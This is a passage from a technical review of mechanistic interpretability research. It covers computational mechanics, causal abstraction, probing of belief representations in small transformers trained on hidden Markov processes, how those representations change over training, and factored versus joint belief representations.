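A macro-level can look orderly and still fail this test. Rosas and colleagues describe another chain with four states and the same two blocks. From states 1 and 3 it moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. From a uniform start, the blocks behave like fair coin flips, so past blocks don't help predict the next one. But the current latent state determines the next block. Here too, an observer who sees only the blocks would consider the two states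 within each block equally likely, so equal probabilities alone don't make merging states harmless. This chain is only weakly lumpable, meaning its blocks form a Markov chain for some starting distributions but not for all.

Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group together detailed histories that give the same prediction for the macro-level's future, and group the macro-level's own histories in the same way. Causal closure holds when the two groupings match, and they prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. A third condition, computational closure, requires only that the causal states of the macro-level be a grouping of the causal states of the detailed process. Causal closure implies computational closure for macro-states that depend only on the current latent state, as blocks do. The converse fails for the coin-flip chain. Its block process has a single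 causal state, which groups all the causal states of the detailed process together, so computational closure holds even though causal closure does not.

*Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, explains causal closure as the ability to control a system at the macroscale without lower-level knowledge, as when someone controls a computer's hardware by changing a program. But the formal definition compares forecasts, and Rosas and colleagues warn that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed process is fully observed.

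Closure is also easy to satisfy. Merging all four states into one gives a closed macro-level, because a constant's future is always known. Pure noise running alongside a process is also closed. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the ε-machines of the different levels, which puts the noise in the same class as the constant. For a network trained to predict tokens, a simpler safeguard is to require that the macro-states preserve the forecast of the tokens, which the two blocks do and the single merged state does not.

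### Causal abstraction matches interventions

Everything so far describes the process and would be true if nobody had ever trained a network on it. The definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose (this is a different Geiger) is about the network. They treat it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a mechanism for each that computes its value from the others. The activations are the low-level variables. A second, smaller model states what the network supposedly computes. An alignment between the two assigns a set of low-level variables to each high-level one, together with a function that translates their values. The small model is an abstraction of the network if

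translate(network after intervention i) = small model after translate(i)

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states that, for every low-level intervention under consideration, intervening and then translating to the high level must give the same result as translating first and then intervening.

For the four-state process, a suitable small model has one intermediate variable, p. The tokens determine p, and p determines the probability that A comes next, which is 0.26 + 0.48p. To test this model, a researcher can run the network on the context B, where p is 0.20, and record the part of the residual stream aligned with p. The researcher then runs the network on the context A, A and overwrites the same part with the recorded values. If the small model is right, the network's probability for A next should fall from 0.701 to 0.356. Geiger and colleagues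 call this an interchange intervention. Because p may lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, they also define a version that changes to a new set of axes, swaps values along one or more of them, and changes back.

Exact agreement between the network and the small model is rarely realistic. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large networks as aiming in practice for approximate abstraction, and measures how close the approximation is by the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in both.

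The small model here describes an ideal observer's reasoning and leaves out the HMM's random moves. Geiger and colleagues keep probability out of their theory because a trained network is deterministic. The observer's belief is deterministic too, since the same context always gives the same p. The HMM's actual latent state has no counterpart in the network because the tokens do not reveal it, but one can look for a belief about the blocks.

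On this process, interchange interventions could not show whether the network holds a four-state belief or only a block belief. The difference between the beliefs in states 1 and 2 is zero in every context, so a swap would replace zero with zero. A researcher could force in a nonzero difference, which no context produces, but the output should not change, because both states imply the same future. A four-state model and a two-state model therefore pass the same tests, and the two-state model is preferable because the additional variables don't affect the predictions.

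Interpretability researchers also use "abstraction" less formally. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained small transformers to fill in masked squares on boards containing simple objects built from several tokens. Partway through the network, the vectors for related tokens converged on shared low-dimensional regions, which they called abstractions. They confirmed that these representations affect the network's decisions by manipulating them. This partly resembles lumping, since different tokens end up with nearly the same representation. The manipulation is a causal test, but they did not specify in advance a full model for the network to match.

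### Breaking the symmetry

The states within a block must differ for a test to show whether a network tracks four states or two blocks. For example, state 1 could emit A with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.7, with the rest of the process unchanged. The belief is then (0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10) after an A, and about (0.11, 0.31, 0.29, 0.29) after A and then B. A network that represents only the block belief can no longer get all four numbers right.

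It can get remarkably close, though. Over the four two-token contexts, weighted by how often they occur, the best linear map from the block belief alone has an R² of 0.97 on the four-state belief. Most of the variation is between the blocks, so a high overall score is almost no evidence that the network separates the states inside them. The informative part is what the block belief leaves unexplained:

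1. For each context, compute the exact four-state belief and add its first two entries to get the block belief p.
2. Regress each of the four probabilities on p and keep the residuals.
3. Fit the probe from the activations to these residuals, and report its R² on them alone.

A network whose residual stream carries p linearly and nothing else would score zero, but a score above zero could still have a simple explanation. The stream might contain a curved function of p, such as its log-odds, which could explain some of the residual. The last token is a bigger concern, because the embedding puts it into the stream anyway. Over the same four contexts, adding the last token to the block belief explains 56 per cent of the variance that the block belief alone leaves unexplained. The score should therefore be compared with that of a regression on p, a few smooth functions of p, and the most recent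 tokens.

A score of zero can mislead as well. In this version of the process, the split within a block hardly matters for prediction, because each move of the machine shrinks the difference between the beliefs in states 1 and 2 to a tenth of its size. After one A, the exact probability of another is 0.645, and an observer who knew only the block belief would give 0.644. Ignoring the split in that context raises the expected loss by about two millionths of a nat, which would barely affect training.

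A fairer test would make the difference between the states within a block last longer. If the first row of the transition matrix becomes (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and the others follow the same pattern, the blocks persist as before, but each move leaves four fifths of the difference in place. The exact probability of a second A rises to 0.652, while the block-only observer's prediction stays at 0.644. The block belief alone would still have an R² of 0.96 on all four states. Ignoring the split now adds about 65 times as much loss as before, but that is still only about 0.00014 nats. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which also uses four-state HMMs, stopped training its networks once they were within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal loss. A network trained to that tolerance could ignore the split completely. To find out whether a network has merged two states, researchers should first calculate how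 much keeping them apart would reduce the loss, and then train until the excess loss is well below that amount.

### A process with adjustable macro-structure

*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tests the hypothesis that agents interacting with a system that has a macro-level will naturally learn abstractions aligned with that level. It trains a transformer on the output of an HMM whose degree of macro-structure can be tuned, and tracks the abstractions represented in the residual stream. The internal representations and dynamics change systematically as the macro-structure parameter varies. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that exposure to macro-structured processes leads to abstractions in deep models.

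A systematic change in the network's representation would not be enough to establish the hypothesis, because the ideal belief also changes with the process. In the four-state example, suppose we vary the difference between the emission probabilities of states 1 and 2. When the difference is zero, all the reachable beliefs lie on a line, and they spread away from it as the difference grows. A transformer that tracked the exact belief would show the same progression, even with no preference for the macro-level. It would be stronger evidence if, at intermediate differences, the network's representation stayed closer to the line than the exact belief does and its predictions were slightly worse as a result. The network would then be discarding detail that has some predictive value, whereas causal states keep all such detail.

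### Does a network discard what it no longer needs?

An ideal abstraction leaves out distinctions that make no difference to the future. Training on next tokens rewards a network for having the information it needs, but it is less clear that anything penalises it for having more. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that the complete history is always a valid world model, meaning a set of states that generates the right responses. It also shows that all the models an agent can calculate in real time reduce to a single canonical one, which extends the ε-machine to systems that receive inputs. The full history and the canonical model predict equally well, so prediction alone does not favour the smaller one.

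In 2026, a forum author tested whether a network discards information that no longer matters, using small transformers trained on HMMs that included a coin flip. The result of the flip affected the process for a while and then became irrelevant. The author expected the network to drop the result at that point, but it remained readable from the residual stream long afterwards. To check that it was useless by then, the author removed the direction that separated the average activations for heads and tails, and the network's predictions did not get worse. Removing the result while it still mattered raised the loss sharply, so the removal method worked.

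The author then tried to make the network discard the coin by narrowing the residual stream. This was not enough, probably because attention could look up the coin again from the tokens in the window. When the process contained several expired coins, the narrower networks did lose some of them, starting with the oldest. The author concluded that transformers may represent beliefs well enough for optimal prediction without representing them minimally.

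That conclusion seems right, though "kept" may be too strong a word. While the coin's token is in the window, attention can copy traces of it to later positions, whether or not training encouraged this. An untrained network would be a useful comparison. In RRXOR, by contrast, the last layer did lose distinctions that no longer affected the next token. Whether a useless distinction survives may depend on the layer, the spare capacity and how easily attention can retrieve the distinction again, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these factors.

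*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* argues that nothing pushes a transformer to compress the past into a summary at each position, because self-attention can look up past tokens at any time. Its method, NextLat, trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network takes the transformer's final-layer vector at one position and the next token, and predicts the final-layer vector at the following position. The loss for this prediction trains both networks.

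The paper proves that if both the next-token predictions and these vector predictions are perfect, each final-layer vector contains all the information in the history that helps predict future tokens. This is because the vector gives the distribution of the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector, which gives the distribution of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. Standard training guarantees only that each vector gives the distribution of the next token.

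The theorem guarantees that the summary is sufficient, but not that it is small. A vector that stored the whole history would satisfy both conditions, because the next vector would store the same history plus one token. NextLat penalises losing information from the vector and later recovering it through attention. Any compression must come from the limited size of the networks and the way training proceeds, so the evidence for it is experimental.

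The most relevant experiment uses random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination have the same possible continuations, so a network that had learned the map should treat them alike. The merging measure below is the share of such pairs for which the network produced identical continuations, which is close to a direct test for causal states. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the final-layer vectors vary.

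| Training | Top prediction is a legal turn | Merging of equivalent routes | Effective rank | Valid routes after random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| several future tokens | 100% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| several future tokens, predicted jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |
| the true map | 100% | 1.00 | – | 100% |

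All four networks always chose a legal next turn, but all fell well short of merging every pair of equivalent routes. NextLat merged the most, but only modestly more than ordinary training, while its effective rank fell to a third. Training on several future tokens lowered the rank almost as much without any gain in merging. A small number of dimensions is therefore a poor measure of abstraction. In the four-state process, for example, p is a single number, yet it takes a different value after every additional A in a run. The paper doesn't analyse the structure of the vectors that NextLat produces, so it doesn't establish whether they encode the current intersection and the destination or some other sufficient summary of the route.

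## How the representation sharpens over training

Shai and colleagues examined a few checkpoints of their Mess3 run and saw the fractal sharpen gradually. So few checkpoints cannot show whether the change was steady or came in steps, whether it ever stopped, or whether the belief stayed in the same part of the residual stream. Answering those questions requires many checkpoints and deciding what to hold fixed while the network changes.

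### Refitting the probe or freezing it

The contexts and their exact beliefs depend only on the process, so a researcher can use the same ones at every checkpoint, and only the activations change. The researcher can refit the probe at each checkpoint, computing a new matrix W and offset c, so that the error measures how well a linear map can recover the belief at that step. Another option is to freeze the probe, fitting W and c once and using them at every checkpoint. The error then also depends on whether the activations still encode the belief in the same way as when the probe was fitted.

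A simple case shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the residual stream holds the Mess3 belief perfectly in one plane and holds nothing else. As training goes on, the plane tilts by an angle θ into directions that used to be empty. A frozen probe then reads every belief as too close to the centre of the triangle, by a factor of cos θ, and its R² is

1 − (1 − cos θ)²

which is 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. If the pattern turns within its own plane instead, R² is 2 cos θ − 1, which is already 0 at 60 degrees. At 120 degrees it is −2, yet the frozen probe would still draw a perfect fractal, because the three states of Mess3 are interchangeable and the pattern maps onto itself. Only the colours would be wrong. A refitted probe would have an R² of 1 throughout.

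Representations in real networks do rotate during training. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on Pythia-70m, a small language model with public checkpoints. The test used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. On activations from its own checkpoint, the dictionary explained 0.91 of the variance. It did not transfer between steps 3,000 and 143,000, where it scored −0.86, worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, the score rose to 0.73. That rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction and its rotated image, so the typical direction had moved about 44 degrees. The rotation did not restore the full 0.91, so something besides orientation had changed. In a much smaller transformer trained on brackets,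 a dictionary transferred from step 30,000 to step 58,000 with little loss, scoring 0.90 to 0.95 without any rotation.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran both kinds of probe on the same checkpoints. Their prompts pair several entities with tasks, add some distracting text and ask for one entity's task. The probe tries to read that task from the residual stream. They followed a 7-billion-parameter language model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a refitted probe fell only to 0.792, so refitting removed about half of the apparent decline.

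That half is not necessarily due to rotation, nor the other half to lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap does not separate the two. A frozen probe also does worse if the network stretches or shifts its activations, or writes something new along the directions the probe reads. A refitted linear probe does worse if the information remains but is encoded in a curved form.

Freezing a probe does not always hurt its performance so much. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses probes for a text's authorship to compare language models before and after post-training. The probes transferred between the two versions with little loss at positions within the text, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. A frozen probe's performance therefore depends on the position where it is applied as well as on its age.

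A refitted probe is the right tool for measuring how well a network represents the belief at each step, and a frozen probe can help show whether that representation has moved. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) points out that a probe's score reflects both the representation and how the probe was fitted, so the number of contexts, the regularisation and the held-out test set should be the same at every checkpoint. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), need no probe. CKA compares the pattern of similarities between contexts at two checkpoints, and rotating the space doesn't affect it. But it covers the whole residual stream, so a large change unrelated to the belief would lower it, and a small change in the belief might not show.

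Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss the period when a representation forms. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) tracked linguistic information through training, using 145 published checkpoints of the language model BERT from runs with five random seeds. The earliest came from step 20,000, by which point performance on many of the probing tasks had already stabilised, so the researchers had to train their own models to get earlier checkpoints.

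### Probe loss beside excess loss

Probe loss alone cannot show whether a sharper representation goes with better predictions, so it should be plotted beside the excess loss. For Mess3, one can work out roughly how the two ought to be related. When a prediction q is off by a small amount Δq, the excess loss is approximately

½ × the sum over tokens of (Δq)² / q

An error Δb in the belief changes the next-token probabilities by 0.659 Δb. Putting this into the formula gives an excess loss, in nats, of between about half and twice the squared distance between the true belief and the mistaken one, depending on the context. A squared error of 0.0004 in the belief should therefore add between 0.0002 and 0.0008 nats to the loss.

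That holds if the network's output relies on the same reading of the residual stream as the probe. If the excess loss were far above this range, the stream would contain a better belief than the one the network used to make predictions. If it were far below, the network would be using information that the linear probe recovers poorly. An excess loss within the range is weaker evidence, because the probe may be following directions that the network does not use.

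Several seeds are needed because one run can have a bump that no other run shares. The individual curves have to be visible, because an average over seeds can hide sudden changes. If sixteen networks each improved in one sudden step, at sixteen different times, their average would slope down smoothly.

### A hundred million steps on Mess3

Farrugia-Roberts measured both quantities on Mess3 in far more detail than the original study had. The paper's motivating hypothesis is that predictable changes in a network's internal structure drive predictable gains in its performance. The loss of large networks falls predictably as training is scaled up, often as a power law, and researchers have separately found interpretable structures inside trained networks. On Mess3, the relevant structure is known and measurable.

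The network has about 142,000 parameters in four layers, each with one attention head of width 8 and an MLP of width 256. Each training step used plain gradient descent on a batch of 64 fresh ten-token sequences. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 such networks for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues, and measured them at each of the first 1,000 steps, then at regular intervals within every tenfold increase. Farrugia-Roberts fitted the probe to the final layer on separate data and computed both the excess loss and the probe loss on a fixed batch of 1,024 held-out sequences.

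The excess loss fell roughly as a power law over the whole run, and the probe loss did the same after a short initial period. A power law has the form A n^−E, where n is the number of training steps, so every tenfold increase in training divides the loss by the same factor, and the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The reconstructed fractals also became visibly crisper.

Over 10 million steps, a network is trained on each possible sequence more than ten thousand times on average. Its steady improvement therefore comes mostly from fitting the same contexts more exactly, whereas large language models are also trained on new text throughout.

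Late in training, the measured excess loss sometimes drops below zero. No predictor can beat the ideal Bayesian observer on average, but one can do so by chance on a particular batch. If the true excess loss is ε, the difference between the two predictors' losses on a single token has a variance of about 2ε. The batch contains 10,240 predictions, so the standard error of the average is the square root of 2ε/10,240, which exceeds ε once ε is below about 0.0002 nats. Below that level, the curve mostly reflects sampling noise in the batch. On Mess3, where the ideal predictions are known, this is easy to fix by averaging the network's KL divergence from them over the contexts. This average removes the noise from sampling the next tokens and can never be negative.

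Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps. The paper's claim of smooth improvement covers only about the first 30 million. By about 50 million steps, the probe loss had started to rise, and it later began to level off above its minimum. So the network's linear representation of the belief was more accurate earlier in training than at the end.

### Passing the ideal on the way to somewhere else

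Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges on an approximation of the exact Bayesian belief. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact belief, as Piotrowski and colleagues had argued, so training may lead to the closest approximation that the architecture can compute. More training may therefore not always help.

The paper turns this into a small model. Take a large batch of sequences and collect the activations for all of them, within the relevant part of the residual stream, into one long vector γ(n), where n is the training step. Suppose that γ(n) approaches a final vector α, and that the squared distance to it follows a power law:

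‖γ(n) − α‖² = A n^−E

Let β be the vector that would encode the exact beliefs, and let δ = β − α be the small gap between the ideal and the place where the network ends up. The squared error against the ideal is then

‖β − γ(n)‖² = A n^−E − 2 (γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is by far the largest, so the error looks like a power law. Late in training, the first two terms vanish and the error settles at ‖δ‖². In between, the second term can outweigh the first if the path to α passes close to β. The error then dips below its final value and rises again.

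In a one-dimensional example, the network's final position is 0, the ideal position is 0.1, and the network's position after n steps is n^−0.5. Its squared error against the ideal is then (n^−0.5 − 0.1)².

| Step n | Position | Squared distance to the final position | Squared error against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
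| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0098 |

The third column falls steadily, while the last reaches zero at step 100 and then climbs towards 0.01. Someone who stopped at step 100 would wrongly conclude that the network had converged to the ideal. The early slope is also misleading, because between steps 1 and 10 the error against the ideal falls by a factor of 17, while the distance that follows the power law falls only by a factor of 10.

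With more dimensions, the size of the dip depends on the angle φ between the direction from which the network approaches α and the direction from α to the ideal. If φ is constant and less than 90 degrees, the lowest error is ‖δ‖² sin²φ. For the error to dip to half its final value, φ has to be 45 degrees. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the dip would hardly show if the network approached from a random direction. A clear dip therefore suggests that the network approaches α from the same side as the ideal, which the model assumes but does not explain.

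The interpretation of the gap δ also depends on whether the probe is refitted at each measurement, as it appears to be. Refitting absorbs any shift, stretch or rotation, so what remains in the probe loss must be a distortion that no linear map can undo. One possible cause, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the final layer may come to hold only the log-probabilities that the softmax needs. These are not linear in the belief, so the predictions would improve while a linear probe recovered the belief less accurately. In that case the excess loss should have kept falling while the probe loss rose, but the paper plots only the probe loss for the long run. Probing the earlier layers would also help test this explanation, since they do not feed the softmax directly.

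Farrugia-Roberts devised the toy model after seeing the upturn, at about 50 million steps, and used it to predict the plateau before it appeared. However, with the angle held constant and the other parameters fitted, the model does not match the measured curve. Farrugia-Roberts calls it merely illustrative, and is also cautious about the power laws because each curve seems to have several stretches with different exponents.

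The largest caveat is that the two losses improve together, but the paper does not establish that the better representation causes the better predictions. On Mess3 the losses could hardly fail to improve together, so RRXOR would be a harder test of the hypothesis. The upturn is more surprising, but it comes from a single run.

### Plateaus and sudden drops on families of Markov chains

Other small transformers learn in distinct stages. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from a set of K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own randomly drawn transition matrix. The network receives the states directly, but not the identity of the chain that produced them, which stays the same throughout each sequence. A belief here is a probability for each chain.

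There are four natural ways to predict the next state, and the paper compares the network's output with all of them.

| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | how often each state has occurred | uses these frequencies directly |
| 2-Gen | what followed earlier visits to the current state | uses these frequencies directly |
| 1-Mem | how often each state has occurred | infers which training chain it is, then uses that chain's memorised matrix |
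| 2-Mem | how often each pair of neighbouring states has occurred | infers which training chain it is, then uses that chain's memorised matrix |

On the training chains, 2-Mem is the best of the four, because recognising a familiar chain takes less evidence than estimating an unfamiliar one. On a new chain, 2-Gen is best, because it doesn't rely on memorisation.

All the networks began with 1-Gen, and what came next depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, a network moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more, its loss plateaued, then dropped abruptly as it adopted 2-Gen. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the network generalised to new chains for a while, then memorised the training chains and lost that ability. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep generalising indefinitely. Their work builds on results from 2024, when Park and colleagues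 reported the four phases and Edelman and colleagues described the circuit behind 2-Gen in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*.

That circuit, the statistical induction head, explains why the drop is so sudden. An attention head in the first layer copies each state into the residual stream at the next position. A head in the second layer then attends to positions where the copied state matches the current one, and reads the state at those positions. Copying and matching are of little use without each other. Near the plateau, the gain is roughly proportional to the product of their strengths, so when both are a tenth of their eventual size, the gain is only about a hundredth of its eventual size.

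Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a version with eight parameters plus positional terms to find out how it leaves the plateau. Because of weak correlations in the data, a little copying and a little matching each slightly lower the loss on their own, so both strengths grow at a slow, constant rate while the loss hardly moves. Once the strengths are large enough, the softmax inside the attention layer amplifies them and the loss drops sharply. The theory predicts that removing the correlation that favours copying should make the copying strength grow with the square of time instead of linearly. The copying strength did grow this way when they removed that correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence.

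The stages also show why individual seeds matter. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same family of 94 chains, at the boundary. Some formed the induction head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Few fell in between, so an average over the runs would describe hardly any of them.

Yet some changes in the same experiments were gradual. A network that memorises chains builds a vector, pooled over the whole sequence, that identifies the chain. Replacing this vector with one from another chain's sequence made the network predict with the other chain's matrix, so the network does use it. Linear decoders suggested that the vector encodes a belief, meaning the probabilities of the different chains, rather than the raw pair counts. Its information about the chain's identity grew through training towards the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains.

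### Subgoals that fade near the output

The late rise in probe loss on Mess3 has a parallel in a different kind of task. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of agents in a grid world (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*). Each agent has a sequence of subgoals, which are coloured cells it must visit in a set order, and the network is never told the sequence. There are four possible subgoals, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

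The researchers trained separate linear probes at every layer for checkpoints between 16,000 and 256,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Probe accuracy jumped from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, but in the last layer it fell after about 100,000 training steps. Each checkpoint had its own probes, so outdated probes cannot explain the decline.

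The network still represented the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues also steered the agent by inserting small linear maps, one per subgoal, in the middle of the network. They tested these maps on longer tasks with the subgoals in new orders. Longer training of the network generally made this steering more successful, even though it made the subgoal harder to read near the output.

This is probably because the last layer only has to supply the next prediction, which is the reason Shai gave for RRXOR. Many moves are right for more than one subgoal, so as the last layer becomes better adapted to predicting moves, it can stop distinguishing between those subgoals. Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the gap between the best layer's probe and the last layer's widened at each of seven successive checkpoints. They caution that this does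 not show the information disappears at the last layer.

On Mess3, the last layer can distort the belief but cannot drop any part of it without predicting worse. Even so, late in training, probing the last layer alone is a poor guide to the rest of the network, and Farrugia-Roberts probed only that layer. The subgoal experiment is also limited because its probes predict the true subgoal rather than an ideal observer's belief about it, so we can't tell how close 50 per cent is to the best possible score.

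### Do the tasks differ, or the measures?

Learning is smooth in some cases and staged in others partly because the tasks differ. In Mess3, using the most recent token lowers the ideal loss by 0.241 nats compared with using no context. The token before it lowers the loss by another 0.044 nats, and the one before that by another 0.015. A network can make these gains one at a time, without first needing two components to work together. In contrast, estimating transitions with an induction head barely lowers the loss until both parts of the head are in place.

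Whether learning looks sudden or gradual also depends partly on the measure and the time axis. On the plateau before an induction head forms, the loss barely changes while the strengths of copying and matching grow at a constant rate, so a plot of those strengths would show gradual learning. On a logarithmic time axis, a change that takes 9,000 steps spans a full factor of ten if it begins at step 1,000, but looks like a vertical drop if it begins at step 1,000,000.

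The choice of measure can make training appear to have a distinct stage. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sentences and concluded that abstraction emerges through phase transitions rather than gradually. They date the transition to the point where the plotted curvature of the loss crosses the plotted number of dimensions that the activations occupy. These quantities have different units, so rescaling either axis moves the crossing. They also found that the network's outputs settled early while the probes' readings kept changing. But the probes are three-layer networks, though the paper describes them as linear, and they seem to have been trained on finished models and then applied to earlier checkpoints. Readings from such probes would keep changing even if the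 representation were only turning towards its final position.

The stages that Gibson and colleagues report are better supported. Near the boundary, a single run either forms the circuit or fails to, whatever axis is used to plot the results. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains at which generalising took over from memorising, as expected if the two solutions compete to develop first.

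Their results and those on Mess3 are compatible if networks switch abruptly between strategies and refine each one gradually. The Mess3 runs may also contain a switch in the short period before the probe loss begins its steady decline, which the dense measurements over the first 1,000 steps could show. A more direct test would train one network on sequences from many versions of Mess3, so that it had to infer both the version and the current state. Refitted probes for the two beliefs, plotted for each seed alongside the excess loss, would show whether the network's knowledge of the version improves abruptly while its belief about the state continues to sharpen gradually.

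## How a network splits a process into parts

A network might have to track two hidden variables: which version of Mess3 it is seeing and which state that version is in. It could hold a single belief over every combination of version and state, or one belief about the version and another about the state. Shai and colleagues (2026) call the first a joint representation and the second a factored representation. They argue that transformers tend to factor, even when factoring makes their predictions worse.

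### Three dimensions or two

Suppose a process has two hidden switches, each set to 0 or 1. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. This belief has three free numbers, so it is a point in a tetrahedron, while a belief over Mess3's three states is a point in a triangle. A factored representation needs only two numbers, the probability p that the first switch is at 0 and the probability q that the second is, so it is a point in a square.

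The third number measures how the switches go together. Every joint belief equals

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)) + c (1, −1, −1, 1)

The first part is the belief of an observer who treats the switches as independent, and c is their covariance. A factored representation keeps p and q and drops c.

| Belief in 00, 01, 10, 11 | p | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
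| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The observer in the first row knows nothing, the one in the second is certain that the switches match, and the one in the third is certain that they differ. These observers should make very different predictions if a later token depends on whether the switches match, but a network that stored only p and q could not tell the three cases apart.

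The beliefs with c = 0 form a curved two-dimensional surface inside the tetrahedron. The surface passes through all four corners, so no flat plane contains it. A network that stored joint beliefs directly would therefore spread its activations over three dimensions even if c were always zero. In that case, the factored form carries the same information in two dimensions. In general, for N variables with d states each, the joint form needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored form needs N(d − 1). For ten three-state variables, that is 59,048 dimensions versus 20.

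### When factoring loses nothing

Factoring is free if c starts at zero and no token ever changes it. Shai and colleagues give the condition in terms of the matrices T(x). Each token's matrix for the whole process must be a tensor product, T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x), which means that the probability of any combined move is the first variable's entry times the second variable's entry. A belief that is a product η₁ ⊗ η₂ then becomes

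η₁T₁(x) ⊗ η₂T₂(x)

and the sum that normalises it is the product of the two separate sums. So the new belief is again a product, and each part of it follows from the old part and the token alone. Shai and colleagues call such a process conditionally independent. They add that a belief that starts out slightly correlated will drift towards a product anyway, since each update shrinks the differences between beliefs.

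A process can fail to split into parts even when its variables don't affect each other. For example, if two fair switches never interact but the token shows only whether they match, a single token moves the belief from the first row of the table to the second or third. However, the variables don't have to be independent in the everyday sense. The symbol that one part emits may change how the next part moves, as long as the observer can identify that symbol from the token.

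### Five processes behind 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested which form a transformer learns by running five small processes side by side and merging their outputs. Three were copies of Mess3, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a noisier setting than the usual one. The other two were copies of the Bloch Walk, which has four symbols. No HMM with finitely many states can generate the Bloch Walk, but Simplex notes that a machine with one quantum bit of memory can. The Bloch Walk's predictive vectors lie in a disc, so they have two free coordinates, like a Mess3 belief.

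At each step, each of the five processes emits one symbol, called a subtoken, and each combination of five subtokens has its own token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. The network receives each token as an arbitrary integer, so the integers don't encode which tokens share a subtoken, or that subtokens exist.

Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional latent space, so a joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. The other 232 dimensions come from products of the beliefs about separate processes: 40 from pairs, 80 from triples, 80 from quadruples and 32 from all five.

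The main network had four layers and a residual stream of width 120, and it trained on sequences of eight tokens. A linear regression from its activations recovered all five belief geometries, and the error fell along with the loss. This result is consistent with the network representing either a joint belief or separate beliefs, because adding up the right entries of a joint belief gives the separate ones. A sum is a linear map, so a linear probe would find the separate beliefs in either case.

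The number of dimensions distinguishes a joint representation from a factored one. Shai and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the activations leaving the last layer, which is the number of principal components that together account for 95 per cent of the variance. By this measure, a joint representation would have about 135 dimensions rather than 242, because its variance would be spread unevenly, and a factored one would have 10. The network's activations had about 100 at initialisation and 11 after training. The count dipped below 10 during training, before the activations had settled into the factored arrangement.

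The starting value of 100 does not indicate a joint belief, because an untrained network gives each of the 433 tokens an unrelated random vector, and these vectors spread over most of the 120 available dimensions. The main network also had too few dimensions to learn the full joint form, which needs 242. The most important control is therefore a network of width 480, which had more than enough room for the joint form but still learned the factored one. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

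In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the subtoken from one process selected the parameters of the next. The condition for lossless factoring still holds because the token reveals every subtoken. The effective dimension again fell to about ten.

### Locating each part

Ten or so dimensions could still mix the five beliefs together. To see where each one lies, Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis:

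1. Choose one process and fix the subtoken sequences of the other four.
2. Run the network on many sequences in which only the chosen process's subtokens vary.
3. Subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the fixed processes.
4. Repeat for many fixed settings, pool the results and find their principal components.

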